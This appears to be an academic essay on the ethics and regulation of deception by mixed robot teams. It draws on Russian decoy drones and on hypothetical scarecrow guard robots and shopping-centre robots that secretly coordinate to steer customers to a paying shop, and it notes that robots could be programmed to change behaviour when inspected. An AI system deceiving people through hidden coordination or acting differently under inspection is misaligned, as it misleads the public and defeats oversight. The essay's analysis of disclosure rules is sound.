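Russia's plan to fly unarmed decoys alongside its armed drones dates from late 2022, according to *Operation False Target*, an Associated Press investigation published in November 2024. The armed drones are mostly Shaheds, an Iranian design that Russia builds under the name Geran. The decoys, some stuffed with rags or foam, look the same on radar as the armed drones. A person familiar with the production said the decoys were meant to create "complete uncertainty" about whether a drone was a deadly weapon or a foam toy.

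Estimates of the decoys' share vary. The same person and Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronics expert, told the Associated Press that it was more than half. Later figures, based on Ukrainian Air Force reports, are mostly lower. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, put the share at 40 to 50 per cent in autumn 2025 and at 38 per cent in December. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 3,065 strike drones among the 5,131 launched that month, so 40 per cent were something else. For April 2026, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* listed 4,335 strike drones out of 6,583, which puts the remainder at about a third.

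The official and institute figures therefore put decoys at about a third to a half of the drones. The share varies with the size of the attack. Anokhin found that decoys could make up as little as a fifth of the drones in small, targeted attacks. On the night of 5–6 December 2025, 353 of 653 drones were decoys.

The mix has since changed because Russia has turned to jet-powered Shaheds, which are harder to shoot down. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 of these in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in late November Ukraine's forces shot down 77 per cent of the jets and stopped 91 per cent of the other drones. About 255 jets and 70 others got past them, which implies that Russia launched roughly 1,100 jets and 800 others. Even if all the others were decoys,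 decoys made up only a little over 40 per cent of the drones launched.

A decoy costs around $10,000, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Russia modified Iran's Shahed-136 drones*, which cites the Institute for Science and International Security. The Associated Press put the cost of an armed drone at about $50,000. Ukrainian military intelligence gives a larger difference. It says the Gerbera, a common decoy made of plywood and foam, costs a tenth as much as a Shahed, according to Militarnyi's *Western components found in Russian Gerbera UAV*.

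Yurii Ihnat, an Air Force spokesman, told the Associated Press that each drone is "just a point on the radar" to the defenders. So they try to stop all of them. A marksman in the same investigation said his unit learned what a drone was carrying only after shooting it down. One drone he shot down had contained rags and foam.

Shooting down every drone, decoys included, is expensive. *Russia's new war tactic* (Bellamy, 2024) points out that a decoy costs a tiny fraction of even a relatively cheap air defence missile. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Ukraine has used its F-16 fighters against drones so heavily that the aircraft are accumulating flying hours at an unsustainable rate. Cheap interceptor drones have eased the problem, and had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May 2026, according to Harasym and colleagues. Maurin, who has a commercial interest in decoys, gives a price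 of $2,500 for one such interceptor. If that is right, Russia may now lose more money than Ukraine when an interceptor destroys a $10,000 decoy.

A simplified calculation shows how decoys help armed drones get through. Suppose the defenders on 5–6 December had 500 shots that never missed. They could have stopped all 300 armed drones if these had come without decoys. With 353 decoys in the sky as well, 153 drones would have got past them, about 70 of them armed. The money spent on the decoys would have bought only about 70 more armed drones, and the defenders could have stopped all 370. In this example, people are hit only because of the decoys, even though the decoys carry no explosives.

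The actual figures are harder to interpret. Anokhin counted 60 hits that night, when there were many decoys. That was 20 per cent of the armed drones, compared with 29 per cent for December as a whole. Large attacks often go deeper into Ukraine, past more defences, and Anokhin thinks their main purpose is to exhaust those defences so that missiles can get through. *Four Years On*, from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise describes cruise missiles following closely behind the drones.

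People on the ground suffer either way. An attack on Kyiv on the night of 20 August 2026 killed 15 people, and drones killed two more during the day, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. Nobody can say how many would have lived without decoys. Decoys also prolong air-raid alerts, which lasted 20 hours in the Kyiv region over one weekend in November 2024. Three decoys came down in neighbouring Moldova within a week.

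Ukrainian defenders have known about the decoys for years, so it is debatable whether the decoys still deceive them. A decoy produces a false radar reading because it looks like an armed drone. But a gunner may correctly believe that each drone has a 60 per cent chance of being armed and still have to fire at it.

Identical robots could put the gunner in the same position. Suppose Russia sent only armed drones, each with a transmitter that made it look like two on radar. The defenders would waste about as many shots on false echoes as they now waste on foam decoys. Using echoes instead of decoys would not make an attack on a power station or a block of flats any more acceptable.

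### Judging one robot by another

In a mixed team, the robots that have a capability make it believable that the others have it too. The Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that Russia began fitting some Shaheds with mock-ups of an air-to-air missile in 2026. Ukrainians had spotted the first Shahed with a real one in late 2025. Pilots would have had less reason to fear the mock-ups if no Shahed had carried a real missile.

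A few real missiles can make many fake ones effective. If losing an aircraft would be a hundred times as bad as letting one drone go, a pilot should turn away whenever the chance that the missile is real exceeds 1 per cent. Two real missiles among a hundred would therefore be enough for the 98 fakes to work as deterrents.

A mixed team might seem to commit a special wrong by exploiting people's sensible habit of judging a thing by others of its kind. This complaint is easier to sympathize with in a peaceful setting. For example, two robots of the same make work on a hospital ward. One detects falls and calls a nurse, while the other only delivers meals. A patient who has seen the first robot get help falls in front of the second and waits for it to call a nurse.

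Sharkey and Sharkey would call this wrongful deception, whatever the hospital intended, because the patient was harmed. Under the wider definition that requires a purpose, it is an accident unless the hospital benefits from the mistake, for example by letting families assume that both robots watch for falls.

The best objection is that people also judge a single robot by its own past behavior. Suppose both robots could detect falls, but the hospital switched this function off at night to save money. A patient who had seen a robot fetch help in the afternoon would fall at midnight and wait just as long. The patient would have the same complaint and the hospital the same excuse. People's tendency to judge one robot by another helps to explain why mixed teams are convincing, but it does not make their deceptions worse.

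### What inspecting one robot reveals

A mixed team's deception may also be harder to uncover. In Pettinati and colleagues' simulations, only the leader has the goal's location. Someone who caught a shill and read its software would find a suspicious instruction to follow the leader at a signal, but nothing about where the crowd was going. If one robot in a team of twelve carries the plan and an inspector examines three at random, the chance of finding it is 25 per cent. If all twelve carried the plan, examining one would be enough.

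Mixed capabilities also keep defenders uncertain. If every drone in a swarm were a decoy, the defenders could relax after opening a few. When 40 per cent of the drones are decoys, defenders who find foam in one learn little about the next.

This could matter morally because people who can't discover a deception can't protect themselves or complain about it. It also makes the deception harder to trace to whoever planned it.

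But capturing identical robots can reveal just as little. An operator could keep the plan on a distant computer and send each robot one movement at a time, so that no robot contained the plan. The operator could also divide the plan among identical robots. Suppose the goal is 640 metres along a road, and three robots store the numbers 215, 803 and 622. Adding these and dropping the thousands gives 640. If the operator chose the first two numbers at random and the third to produce the right total, anyone who captured two of the robots would learn nothing about how far along the road the goal was.

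A mixed team can also be easy to inspect. If every robot carried a full list of the team's members and what each could do, opening one scarecrow would expose the whole patrol. Ease of inspection depends on where the operators put the information, so this candidate fails the replacement test as well. In practice, though, checking a sample of robots, as an inspector might do with cars from a production line, may reveal very little about what a mixed team is doing.

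### People beside the weakest robots

Mixed teams often sacrifice their weak members to protect their strong ones. The bluffing birds in Davis and Arkin's mobs faced the greatest danger if the predator attacked, and Russia sacrifices foam drones so that armed drones and missiles can get through. If all the members are machines, only property is lost. Sacrificing machines can even be admirable, as when a decoy saves a tank crew, but an army deserves no credit for using decoys to protect weapons that go on to hit a block of flats.

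The ethics change if people work with the robots. Suppose each of the eight robots at the medicine store needs a person to walk beside it and open gates. If someone attacks that person, a working robot detects the attack and calls for help, but a scarecrow does nothing. Thieves can't tell the robots apart, so they attack at random, ten times a year. Half of the attacks beside a scarecrow cause a serious injury, compared with one in ten beside a working robot.

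| Patrol | Serious injuries a year | Risk to a person beside a scarecrow | Risk to a person beside a working robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four working robots, four scarecrows | 3 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Eight robots with part-time sensors | 3 | – | 0.375 |

The number of injuries is the same with the mixed patrol as with the eight identical robots. But in the mixed patrol, four people face five times the risk their colleagues do and may not know it, which gives them a complaint about fairness that nobody on the identical patrol has.

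Someone who cares only about the total harm will see no difference. A better objection is that the staff rota causes the unfairness, not the robots. If the operator moved people between robots every night, each person would face a risk of 0.375 over the year, with or without scarecrows. But this works because it puts everyone in the same position again, as replacing the robots did. Since the operator can remove the unfairness, it has no excuse for leaving it.

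Both patrols also expose people to a danger that working sensors would reduce, and sharing a risk equally does not make it acceptable. The people on patrol should at least know about the danger before they agree to the work. An operator may be tempted not to tell them, because eight more people could then reveal the secret, but keeping it from them means that the team deceives its own members as well as the thieves.

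This candidate therefore survives, but only if the team includes people and the danger follows the difference between the robots.

### Harmless robots as targets

Robots outside the team may also be at risk. If dangerous robots and harmless ones look alike, people who fear the dangerous ones may attack anything similar, including robots that carry medicine or search for survivors.

Decoys do not necessarily have this effect. A Gerbera imitates an armed drone, so it gives defenders no new reason to fear aircraft that don't look like armed drones. If defenders learned to tell the two apart, they could safely ignore the Gerbera.

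But once defenders ignore a type of drone, an attacker gains by arming some of them. In October 2025, Ihnat warned that decoys such as the Gerbera could carry explosives (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*). The Institute for the Study of War has described Gerberas with cameras and radio control pursuing moving targets. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence published details of a new version, the Gerbera-2, with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres. In Danaher's terms, a fleet that began by feigning a capacity now also hides one, because some of its apparent decoys are armed.

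A small number of armed lookalikes can put many harmless robots in danger. Suppose 50 small foam aircraft deliver blood to a hospital each day. Shooting one down causes one death on average, while letting an armed lookalike through causes ten. If there are four lookalikes a day, a gunner who can't tell the aircraft apart and wants to save as many lives as possible should let them all pass, because shooting them all down would prevent 40 deaths but cause 50. If there are six, shooting would prevent 60 deaths, so the gunner should fire at every aircraft, including the 50 carrying blood.

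The identical drones with false echoes would not lead to this. The echoes would make an attack look larger, as decoys do, but they could not be fitted with warheads. The operators would have no stock of harmless aircraft to arm later, and so no easy way to make small foam aircraft frightening. The replacement therefore changes the verdict, because the mixed team endangers outsiders in a way the identical team does not.

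The strongest objection is that a team of identical robots can also endanger harmless vehicles. Every vehicle in the false medical convoy was carrying weapons, and the trick still made real ambulances less safe. But the convoy had to make dangerous vehicles seem harmless, whereas the makers of decoys only wanted a force to look bigger. A mixed team can go from exaggerating its size to disguising a weapon as a harmless decoy by adding a warhead to an aircraft it already has.

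The defenders also bear some responsibility, and should tell armed aircraft from those carrying blood if they can do so safely. If they can't, it is hard to blame them for firing. So far the evidence for this danger is indirect. Ukrainian accounts describe defenders trying to stop every drone in an attack, but they do not describe defenders shooting down medical drones because they resembled decoys.

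The danger also exists outside war. Suppose a security firm buys twelve robots of the model that the local fire service uses in floods, and arms only two of them so that burglars will think all twelve are armed. A man who has seen an armed one injure his neighbour may refuse to open his door to a rescue robot during a flood. The firm could have misled burglars equally well with a model that looked nothing like a rescue robot, without making him afraid of the robots sent to help him.

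This extra complaint applies to teams whose harmless members resemble robots that other people depend on. As with the people beside the scarecrows, the people who have it are not the ones the team set out to deceive. A burglar has no more reason to object to ten unarmed robots than to a team of identical robots that gives him the same false impression, but the man in the flooded house does have an extra reason to object.

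## Rules and disclosure for robot teams

In 2018 Arkin wrote in Technology and Society that there were "absolutely no guidelines for researchers in this space", and suggested that roboticists or outsiders might need to create some. Some guidance already existed. A British group had published a principle on deceptive robots in 2011, and a committee that Arkin co-chaired for the IEEE, an engineers' association that sets technical standards, had issued draft recommendations in December 2017. The committee has since finished them, and the European Union has passed a law that covers some deception by machines. But most of these rules apply to one robot or system at a time, so a team can still mislead people even if each robot complies.

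Suppose a shopping centre has several robots that give advice, each with the word "robot" on its chest. They have different names and voices, and behave as if they were strangers. The centre has three shoe shops of similar quality, and one, Finch's, pays the centre's owner for extra customers. The robots recognise people they have met and tell one another by radio what each person has heard.

A customer asks three robots in turn which of three shops to buy shoes from. The first robot picks a shop at random. If it picks Finch's, the other two recommend Finch's as well. If it picks one of the other two shops, the second robot recommends the other of those two, and the third chooses between them at random. Out of 900 customers, about 300 hear all three robots recommend Finch's. If the robots chose independently, only about 33 would. No customer hears all three robots recommend either of the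 other shops.

Yet each robot recommends each shop to a third of its customers, so anyone who tested the robots one at a time would find them impartial.

### Voluntary guidance

The IEEE Global Initiative published its final advice in 2019, in the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*. Its recommendations on deception concern affective systems, which respond to people's emotions or influence them. In general, deception "may be acceptable" when it benefits the person deceived and not the agent, for example in search and rescue or in the care of children and older people. The designer must also give a logical and reasonable justification for any deception, and an external authority, such as a regulator, should certify that justification.

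The IEEE Global Initiative's 2017 draft chapter, *Affective Computing*, also would have required people to opt in and to know in which contexts the system was allowed to deceive them. The committee dropped this condition from the final edition and instead asked whether the non-consensual nature of deception should restrict the use of such systems.

The shopping centre's robots fail the main recommendation because their deception benefits Finch's and the owner. But a reviewer who examined only one robot would find no deception to justify or certify. The committee's advice on nudging, or subtly influencing behaviour, is more useful here. The committee calls for an explicit opt-in and for records that let users find out "how, why, and by whom they were nudged". An honest record of why the third robot recommended Finch's would have to include the radio message it received.

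None of this is binding, and the draft carried a disclaimer that it gave the views of committee members, not of the IEEE. By 2017 the IEEE Global Initiative was also developing formal standards on transparency and on nudging by robots. A later IEEE project concerns AI systems that emulate empathy. A paper from that project, *When is deception OK?* (2024), lists its title question among those that "do not have easy answers".

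The British principle comes from a meeting that two research councils held in 2010. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) gives it in two versions. The more legal one is that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and that their machine nature should be transparent. The plainer one forbids using "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit such users. The group worried, among other things, that a manufacturer might claim a much-loved robot toy had needs and charge its owner for meeting them. The principles are not law, but they form part of BS 8611, a 2016 British Standard on the ethical design of robots.

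The labels make it clear that the shopping robots are machines, and most customers are not especially vulnerable. The principle might protect a child who mistook the robots' agreement for three independent opinions, but it offers other customers little protection.

The group's practical suggestions would help more. Boden and colleagues think that anyone who deals with a robot should be able to find out what it is, and perhaps what its makers really built it to do. They suggest a public register of who is responsible for each robot, like Britain's register of car keepers. A customer who looked up all three robots would find that they had the same owner. A rival shop might check the register, though few customers would do so over a pair of shoes.

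### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but in July 2026 Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed its duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and education. The regulation did not delay the rules that matter most for deception. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for most high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, gives a 12-month delay for AI in regulated products.

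| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulative or deceptive techniques | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

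All but the last two therefore apply as of December 2026. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the law of war governs an army's decoys instead.

Article 50 of the Act requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply. Providers need not give notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with a machine, and visible mechanical parts help to make it obvious. But the Commission does not allow this exception where the public includes people who may find it less obvious, such as children. The shopping robots therefore need their labels even if they look like robots.

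One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough to satisfy Article 50, so the labels probably comply. Customers learn from them that each adviser is a machine, but not that the machines are working together.

The guidelines are stricter about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. Agents should also disclose whom they are acting for. If this applied to the shopping robots, a customer would hear three times that a robot was working for the centre, and might become suspicious. It is unclear whether a robot that only gives advice is an agent in this sense. Even if it is, naming the centre would not reveal the payments from Finch's.

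A robot that never speaks to anyone may escape the duty to disclose. Suppose the owner sends another robot to queue outside Finch's with a shopping bag, as if on an errand, so that the shop looks popular. Article 50 covers systems that interact directly with people, which the Commission takes to mean a two-way exchange of information or actions. Customers who only see the queue have no exchange with the robot. The same would be true of the shill outside the stadium.

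Article 5 bans deceptive techniques only if they meet several conditions. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it must be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* (2025) reported that websites could no longer use AI to trick people into spending money, which makes the ban sound broader than it is.

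Buying shoes at Finch's instead of next door is hardly a significant harm. Financial harm counts under the Commission's guidance, according to EPR, a European network of rehabilitation services, so the ban might apply if the robots steered people to a lender that charged ruinous interest. Article 5 also mentions harm to groups, and a regulator could argue that small losses add up. If 200,000 customers each overpaid by €5, together they would lose €1 million. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument.

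What counts as one system also matters. If a central program runs all the robots, a regulator could treat the fleet as a single system and examine its recommendations together. This would be harder if the robots came from three manufacturers and the owner had linked them only by radio. The duty in Article 50 falls on whoever provides a system, and a manufacturer may not know which other robots its own will work with.

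Consumer law is more likely to cover the scheme. The European Commission points out that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which prohibits misleading actions and omissions by traders, applies alongside the AI Act. The directive regulates the trader, so the number of machines makes no difference. It doesn't require significant harm, and it can apply when every statement is true but the overall presentation deceives people. But the practice must be likely to cause an average consumer to make a commercial decision they would not otherwise have made. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that entering a shop can be such a decision.

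The robot in the queue may be an even clearer case, because the directive always forbids traders to pose as consumers. But the directive covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it would not apply if a political group used robots to draw a crowd away from a rival's rally.

### Rules for whole teams

No existing rule deals directly with robots that hide their cooperation. A new rule could make operators disclose it, but it would have to specify which cooperation to disclose, because nearly all robots in a building exchange some information, if only to avoid collisions. A workable rule could require disclosure when what a robot tells or shows people depends on what other robots have told or shown them. Under this rule, the shopping robots would need a notice, but two cleaning robots that give way to each other would not.

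The operator should also disclose who benefits. The IEEE Global Initiative recommends disclosing this when governments use nudging, along with any deception. If the same rule applied to businesses, the centre would have to name Finch's as a beneficiary.

Disclosure alone may not be enough. The adults in Salomons and colleagues' picture game could presumably guess that the three robots came from the same laboratory, but often followed them anyway. A notice that the robots belong to the same owner might have as little effect. A more specific statement, such as "We have told each other what you asked", would be harder to ignore. For robots that don't speak, a shared colour or badge could show that they belong together, but not what they were doing.

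Another remedy is to review the team as a whole. A reviewer could detect coordination without testing every combination of robots a customer might meet, of which there are 63 for a team of six and 4,095 for a team of twelve. If 30 test customers each asked three robots about shoes, about ten would hear all three recommend Finch's, compared with about one if the robots chose independently.

The operator should be responsible for arranging the review, because the operator decides which robots work together. The operator would need to repeat it after changing the robots' software or roles, and more often if the robots keep learning. A dishonest operator could still program the robots to stop coordinating when they recognised an inspector, much as Volkswagen programmed cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests.

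Records would make coordinated deception easier to discover. They should show what each robot said and did, which messages it had received beforehand, and who set its goals. An investigator could then see that one robot changed its recommendation after hearing from another, and could more easily settle who is to blame. A list of roles would be simpler to keep, but a team that learned to deceive might have no robot listed as a shill.

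The records would put customers' privacy at risk, because they would show in detail where customers went and whom they talked to. The operator could reduce this risk by deleting names and faces quickly and keeping the rest only long enough for people to complain.

The simplest rule would ban operators from using robots as shills, that is, robots that pose as customers or bystanders to influence other people. This would cover the robot in the queue and the one outside the stadium, even though neither needs to speak. It would not apply to scarecrows, because they pose as guards.

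The ban should depend on why the operator sent the robot, because a delivery robot that joins a queue to collect an order may attract other customers by accident. Purpose would sometimes be hard to prove, but the records could help to show it. The ban would also need narrow exceptions for research with volunteers and perhaps for police work. Ordinary businesses would lose little, because a robot can do almost any honest job without pretending to be a member of the public.

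### Announcing the rules but not each use

Disclosure would also defeat some deceptions that may be worth keeping, such as the scarecrows at the medicine store.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that the public can know the rules without knowing when anyone is using them. Bus passengers know that some ticket inspectors wear plain clothes but can't tell which passengers are inspectors. EU law treats undercover policing in a similar way. According to the European Commission, police may use AI systems that do not identify themselves if a law specifies the purposes and circumstances and protects third parties' rights. The law does not have to name each system.

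The IEEE committee suggested something similar in its 2017 draft for systems that need to be opaque in some contexts, such as emotional therapy. It suggested that these systems need not be transparent while in use, but that responsible people should be able to inspect how they work. The medicine store could tell a regulator in confidence how many scarecrows it had and where they patrolled. The regulator could then check that nobody was relying on one for protection.

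General notices, however, can weaken deterrence. If the store disclosed on a sign that half its robots were decoys, thieves would know the true chance of capture, 0.3, and the scarecrows would deter nobody. A citywide notice that any patrol might include decoys would preserve some deterrence. A thief who thought it equally likely that the store had four scarecrows or none would expect a 0.45 chance of capture. Suppose four of the ten thieves would try at that risk. On average 2.8 would succeed, compared with 1.4 if nobody suspected the scarecrows and 4.2 if there were no scarecrows. The notice would halve the benefit of the scarecrows. It would also make honest patrols, like the one at the nearby pharmacy, less of a deterrent.

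A notice that the robots work together, and that Finch's pays for customers, would remove most of the shopping centre's advantage. It would give people good reason to discount the robots' agreement, even if it revealed nothing about any particular recommendation. A rule for robot teams should not let the owner hide this notice in the centre's terms and conditions. The Commission already rejects that method for telling people that they are dealing with a machine.
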